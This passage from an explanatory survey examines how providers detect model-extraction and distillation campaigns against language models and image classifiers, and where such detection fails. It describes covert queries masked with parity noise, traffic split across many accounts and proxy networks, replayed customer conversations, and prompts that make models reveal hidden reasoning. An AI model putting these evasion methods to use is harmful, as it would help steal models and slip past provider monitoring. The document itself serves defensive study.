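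Anthropic says the pattern became clear when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability. In the DeepSeek campaign, accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. Anthropic traced the campaigns to companies through network addresses and other request metadata, which a detector that reads only the text would not have.

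The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a smaller case, in which attackers sent Google's model Gemini over 100,000 prompts intended to make it reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The prompts covered many tasks in languages other than English, and Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time. Google attributes extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, not to a particular firm.

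OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes a campaign targeting its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* cites figures from that disclosure of about 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. OpenAI says the attempts did not necessarily succeed.

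*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes the largest reported campaign. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, several times the 20 to 30 million queries in the largest image attacks described earlier. The operators added the same prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, a repeated pattern much like the SQuAD template.

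These campaigns used written prompts, not GANs or Jacobian steps, so detectors that rely on traces of those methods would have had none to detect.

The next table shows the average number of requests per account, calculated from the reported totals. These averages are rough, and some accounts may have sent far more requests than others.

| Reported activity | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
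|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | about 670 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | almost 3 million | 3,500 | about 860 |
| OpenAI campaign, two days in July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

By February's figures, an average account's whole history would fill less than half of one 1,500-query window. Four requests from one user would be far too few for PRADA. The provider therefore has to combine accounts, but doing so also mixes the attack with other traffic. Anthropic describes one proxy network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

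### Customers' conversations as queries

Some of the alleged campaigns used real people's requests. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of the same practice. It says Xiaomi saved users' conversations with its own models and later replayed them through Claude in more than 400,000 requests.

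This is close to the case Khilar warned about, in which attack queries have the same distribution as ordinary traffic. Because the requests are genuine, none would look unusual on its own. A detector might still pick up a mix of subjects or languages that differs from Claude's usual traffic, or any fixed instructions the company adds. Replayed conversations could also differ in timing from live ones.

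According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. A buyer of such records sends the model no queries of its own, so even a perfect detector of attack queries would not find the buyer. The provider would have to find the service that collected and sold the conversations.

Anthropic now combines text classifiers with signs that an account belongs to a proxy network, and it can require suspicious users to verify their identity. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend similar measures in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and to compare activity across providers. They also suggest subtly altering answers to suspected attackers, which would pose the same risks to wrongly flagged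 users as similar defences for image models.

### Accusations and replies

The companies that made the accusations also made the attributions. Anthropic's reports give totals, sample prompts and the kinds of evidence it used, but outsiders cannot use these to recalculate how many exchanges belonged to each company or how many honest customers its detectors flagged. OpenAI linked a core group in the July campaign to Moonshot, but it was unsure whether all the operators belonged together. Johnson notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

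The US agencies' advisory supports the broader accusation. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China has publicly rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

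Moonshot denied in July that its model Kimi K3 came from distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) in June. The article quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who says that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to slow China's progress.

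Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate, but objects to fake accounts and copying without permission. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that the American companies themselves face widespread accusations of training on other people's data without permission. These accusations are relevant to how much sympathy the companies deserve, but not to whether the campaigns took place.

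## How far detection from queries can go

Researchers have tested the detectors described so far against only a few known attacks, so good results don't show that a detector would catch a new one. A cryptographer would want a proof covering every possible attack, usually by showing that any successful attack would also solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) shows that, for at least one common kind of model, a defence that only watches queries almost certainly can't have such a proof.

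### What a guarantee would require

Karchmer calls these defences *observational*, because they try to detect copying by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. A guarantee has two parts:

- *Completeness* means that honest clients can use the model freely.
- *Soundness* means that the defence catches clients who try to copy the model and stops them from succeeding.

Either part is easy alone. A service that accepts every query is complete, and one that refuses every query is sound.

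A defence could in principle achieve both if the model is hard to learn from random examples. In *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct"), the learner receives random inputs with their labels, while in learning with *membership queries*, the learner chooses the inputs. Some functions are easy to learn with membership queries but seem infeasible to learn from random examples. Suppose the target model computes such a function, honest clients send random inputs, and the defence admits only clients whose queries are random. The defence would then serve every honest client, and a thief who got past it would have only random examples, which are not enough to copy the model.

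This argument requires the defence to distinguish random queries from chosen ones. Karchmer proves, under a widely used cryptographic assumption, that no efficient defence can do this reliably for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. (A tree has polynomial size if its size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs, and a defence is efficient if its running time is limited in the same way.) Under this assumption, an efficient defence for these models can't be sound if it is complete even in a basic sense.

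### Queries that hide their purpose

The proof uses *covert learning*. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) introduced the idea with the example of a biologist whose experiments are public and who wants to learn from the results without letting observers learn the same thing. In model stealing, the attacker is like the biologist, and the provider is an observer.

A covert learner must end up with a good model, while an efficient observer must learn no more than it could from some random examples. Formally, a program given only random examples must be able to produce a fake record of queries and answers that no efficient test can tell from the real one.

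The simplest case is a *parity function*, which adds up the bits at certain hidden positions of a string and returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Suppose the strings have four bits and the hidden positions are the first and third. An attacker who wasn't trying to avoid detection would send 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, and each answer would show whether the position holding the 1 counts. Any monitor would notice strings like these among random ones.

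A covert attacker who wants the answer for 1000 first sends random strings, including 0110 and 1101, and receives 1 for both. Adding these two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives 1011. The attacker flips a random bit, say the last, to get a mask of 1010, then adds the mask to 1000 and sends the result, 0010. The target answers 1. Adding the two earlier answers gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the answer for 1000 is 1, which means the first bit affects the target's output. If the attacker had flipped the third bit instead, the result would have been wrong, but the attacker can repeat the query with new masks and take the majority result.

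The flipped bits protect the mask. Each bit of the mask is a parity over the attacker's secret choice of examples, with occasional errors. Recovering a hidden parity from random examples with errors is the *learning parity with noise* (LPN) problem. Linear algebra solves it quickly without errors, but nobody knows a fast method with them. In Canetti and Karchmer's version, the target's answers also contain errors, since otherwise an observer could learn the parity function from the random examples.

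For decision trees, the attacker has to combine many answers statistically because it can't decode each one separately. The proof also needs the stronger assumption that LPN stays hard even for algorithms allowed much more than polynomial time.

Karchmer's theorem follows from covert learning by contradiction. If an efficient monitor flagged covert attackers clearly more often than honest clients, it could be used to tell masked queries from random ones, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient method can do so. An efficient monitor must therefore either admit the attacker or turn away honest clients. The attacker doesn't need to know how the monitor works or adapt queries to earlier answers. The attacker's queries do differ from honest ones, but under this assumption an efficient monitor can't reliably detect the difference.

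### What the theorem does not cover

Canetti and Karchmer's decision-tree result assumes that honest inputs are uniformly random strings of bits. Karchmer extends covert learning to some distributions in which the bits are independent but not equally likely to be 0 or 1, though only for functions that depend on very few of the bits, such as about ten out of 1,024. Photographs fit neither case because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A masked query would look like noise among photographs, and several detectors recognize noise easily.

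Because neural networks can compute decision trees, the theorem implies that no efficient query monitor can have a guarantee that covers every network and every kind of honest traffic. A proof that a monitor works would have to rely on something specific about the network or its users, and nobody has yet found a suitable property for the networks that companies sell access to. The theorem doesn't provide a way to steal an image classifier or a chatbot undetected, or show that a covert attack would be practical, since a polynomial number of queries can still be enormous.

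The theorem also doesn't cover evidence from outside the queries, such as payment details, or defences like MISLEADER that change the answers for everyone. Those defences have their own limits, though. For models that give yes-or-no answers, *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that if a defence sometimes returns a random wrong answer, an attacker can overcome it with only a logarithmic factor more queries.

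Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) reach a similar conclusion about adding independent noise to numerical answers. When the target is a linear model, an attacker can halve the copy's expected squared error by making about twice as many queries, so the noise delays the attacker but doesn't limit how good the copy can get. Wang and colleagues also show that noise that depends on the queries can protect a model much better, though any noise makes the answers less useful to honest clients.

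### Near-copies and stored queries

Hooda and colleagues studied the narrower question of how well a detector can work if it stores past queries and flags new ones that are too similar. They focused on searches for adversarial examples, but JBDA and DFME also send queries that are similar to each other.

Their simplest model has inputs that are single numbers. Every ordinary input lies near a different whole number, and the detector rounds each query and flags it if an earlier query rounded to the same number. The attacker takes an ordinary input and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\beta$. If $\alpha_{fp}$ is the false-positive rate, the detection rate $\alpha_{det}$ satisfies

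$$\alpha_{det} \le 1 - 2\big(1-\Phi(0.5/\beta)\big)(1-\alpha_{fp}),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $z$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 68.6% of the noisy queries. Accepting 10% false positives raises this only to 71.4%. Doubling the noise lowers it to 38.9%.

For images, the bound becomes

$$\alpha_{det} \le \Pr\Big[\lVert\delta\rVert \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{fp}}\Big],$$

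where $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the image and $M$ is the average distance between two ordinary images. $K_L$ and $K_U$ are the smallest and largest factors by which the detector's features stretch distances. Since $K_U/K_L$ is at least 1, the bound matters only when the attacker's changes are about as large as the distance between unrelated images. It allows almost perfect detection of the tiny shifts in DFME, with hardly any false positives.

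Experiments provide better evidence for a practical trade-off. Hooda's group tested two detectors on up to a million images and found that catching more attack queries always meant flagging more ordinary ones. Larger changes were harder to detect, but they also gave the attacker worse estimates of the target's slopes.

False positives also increase with the size of the store, because the rate in the image bound is for a single pair of ordinary images. If unrelated images match by accident once in a million comparisons, and the comparisons are independent, a detector that compares each new image with a million stored ones would flag about 63% of ordinary images. The defender has to require closer matches as the store grows, or delete old queries and miss slow attacks.

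### Ten attacks in 100,000 windows

Because attacks are rare, a detector with a low false-positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service checks 100,000 traffic windows a day, ten of which contain an attack, and the detector catches all ten. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* reports a false-positive rate of 0.3%. At that rate, the detector flags $99{,}990 \times 0.003 \approx 300$ attack-free windows, so only 10 of its roughly 310 alarms, or 3.2%, are real.

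| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.3% | 300 | 3.2% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 91% |

If each window held only one customer's queries, a service that blocked an account after every alarm would block 30 innocent customers for every attacker. If windows mixed many customers' queries, one false alarm could affect every customer in the window.

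Human review is more realistic, but at ten minutes per alarm, 310 alarms take almost 52 hours, which is more than a day's work for six people. About 30 of every 31 alarms are false, so reviewers may start dismissing them too quickly. They also need evidence that the detector doesn't use, such as who pays for the account, because rereading the queries may not show whether an alarm is real.

The service could wait for two alarms in a row from the same customer. If false alarms were independent, this would cut them from 300 a day to about one. But a customer with an honest, unusual use for the model would probably trigger the detector every time, so the real reduction would be smaller.

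The true false-positive rate may also be higher than 0.3%. Khilar ran a version of the same test on real chat traffic, with a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks, but it gave them in 11.6%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Khilar's windows covered a week of traffic from many accounts, but ordinary traffic clearly changes more than a fixed collection of test questions does.

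Counting many windows can hide this problem. One of Khilar's other detectors raised no false alarms in 960 windows, but the windows came from only 24 weeks. Windows from the same week share news stories, homework deadlines and other trends, so they aren't independent tests. A detector that raises false alarms in 12% of weeks still has about a 5% chance of raising none in 24 weeks, so the test can't rule out a weekly rate of up to about 12%.

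Larger windows would mean fewer tests and fewer false alarms. But if the service combined all 100,000 windows into one, the ten attacks would make up at most 0.01% of the queries. Liu's group missed about two in five windows even when attackers sent 5% of the queries.

### Traffic split over many accounts

If a detector examines each account separately, attackers can get around it by opening more accounts, as in the campaigns Anthropic reported. Hooda's group report that SEAT forced attackers to open as many as 65 accounts to steal one model. That is a success for the defence only if accounts are expensive or hard to open.

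The defender can instead look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Khilar tested this on WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, by replacing 50 ordinary accounts with attackers that each sent about as many queries as an ordinary user. Detectors that judged accounts separately caught almost nothing. The best group detector measured whether accounts departed from normal topics in the same direction. It caught every campaign that sent generated maths problems in 17 weeks of traffic that Khilar had not used to design it, with false alarms in 1.9% of tests. When half of each attacker's queries were ordinary, it still caught 57% of these campaigns.

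However, attackers made up at least 14% of the accounts in these tests. Khilar found no detector that reliably caught campaigns at an acceptable false-alarm rate when attackers made up 2.5% of accounts or less. Fifty attackers among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%.

The detector also responds to any coordinated change of topic. When Khilar simulated an honest team running a standard set of maths problems from ten accounts, the detector flagged it every time. Khilar shows that if an honest group with exactly the same query distribution as the attackers appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks, a detector with false-alarm rate $\alpha$ has a detection rate of at most $\alpha/\pi$. If such a group appears one week in five and the defender tolerates 1% false alarms, the detection rate can't exceed 5%. Unlike Karchmer's theorem, this limit needs no cryptographic assumption, because no amount of computation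 can distinguish two groups with the same query distribution.

Defenders have several replies:

- They can combine queries with other evidence. When Khilar assumed that payment or network records had already exposed 30% of a campaign's accounts, comparing topics recovered 96% to 100% of all its accounts. This test used favourable thresholds and assumed that the defender knew the campaign's size.
- They can add up evidence over time. If attackers differ even slightly from users, a longer record makes the difference clearer, so imitation delays detection without preventing it. The attacker may have finished by then.
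- They can keep old reference data that new traffic can't change. A campaign that grew slowly enough to become part of the "normal" traffic cut the best detector's success from 98% to 32%.
- They can slow down a suspicious group at random times and see whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations this exposed every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time.

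As with PRADA, evading detection makes the attack less productive. Khilar measured the effect on a small language model trained on the answers. With 3,000 queries, an easily detected campaign raised the model's score on school maths problems by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the test covered only one small model and 400 problems.

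Khilar also derives a limit on how much an attacker can hide if the provider knows which accounts to watch. Suppose 1.48% of ordinary queries are useful for copying a certain skill, and the attacker sends 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks. If the attacker sent the same mix as everyone else, about 291 of these would be useful. The attacker can add only about 51 more useful queries before the provider can expect to detect the attack at a 1% false-alarm rate. This allowance grows with the square root of the traffic, so four times as many queries allow only twice as many extra useful ones.

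### Attackers who own natural data

These limits matter less to an attacker who has useful queries from real people, such as a company that forwards its own customers' requests. The forwarded requests might still differ from the provider's usual traffic, for example if the company forwards only difficult ones or mixes several people's conversations in one account. Khilar did not simulate this and considers it the most important open experiment.

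For image classifiers, Shafran and colleagues offer defenders some reassurance in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*. The usual argument is that a thief avoids two costs, collecting data and labelling it. But an attacker who has already collected data much like the target's own saves only the labelling, and could have paid people to do that instead. If $q$ is the number of queries, $p$ the price of each, $n$ the number of examples to label by hand and $h$ the cost of labelling each one, copying saves money only when

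$$q\,p < n\,h .$$

Collecting suitable photographs costs the same whether an attacker uses them to steal a model or to train their own. Attackers with plenty of these photographs are the hardest to detect, but they may therefore gain little from stealing the model. Attackers with no data have more to gain, but they need far more queries, and the queries they invent are easier to recognize.

This is less reassuring when the answers are expensive to get any other way. A photograph of a skin lesion may need a specialist's diagnosis, and a chatbot's answer to a programming question can replace hours of expert work. A company with many customers already collects their requests but lacks the answers. The comparison also leaves out attackers who want a substitute only to make adversarial examples, since they may be willing to pay more than the labels are worth.

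But copying a chatbot's answers doesn't always transfer much ability. In another of Khilar's experiments, a small model gained 9.8 points on the maths test from 100 queries and nothing more from 900. Khilar's explanation is that the model could already do the maths and learned only the expected answer format. Ordinary-looking queries worked just as well here, so the attacker could hide without losing any of the gain. A hundred queries are also too few to trigger most detectors.
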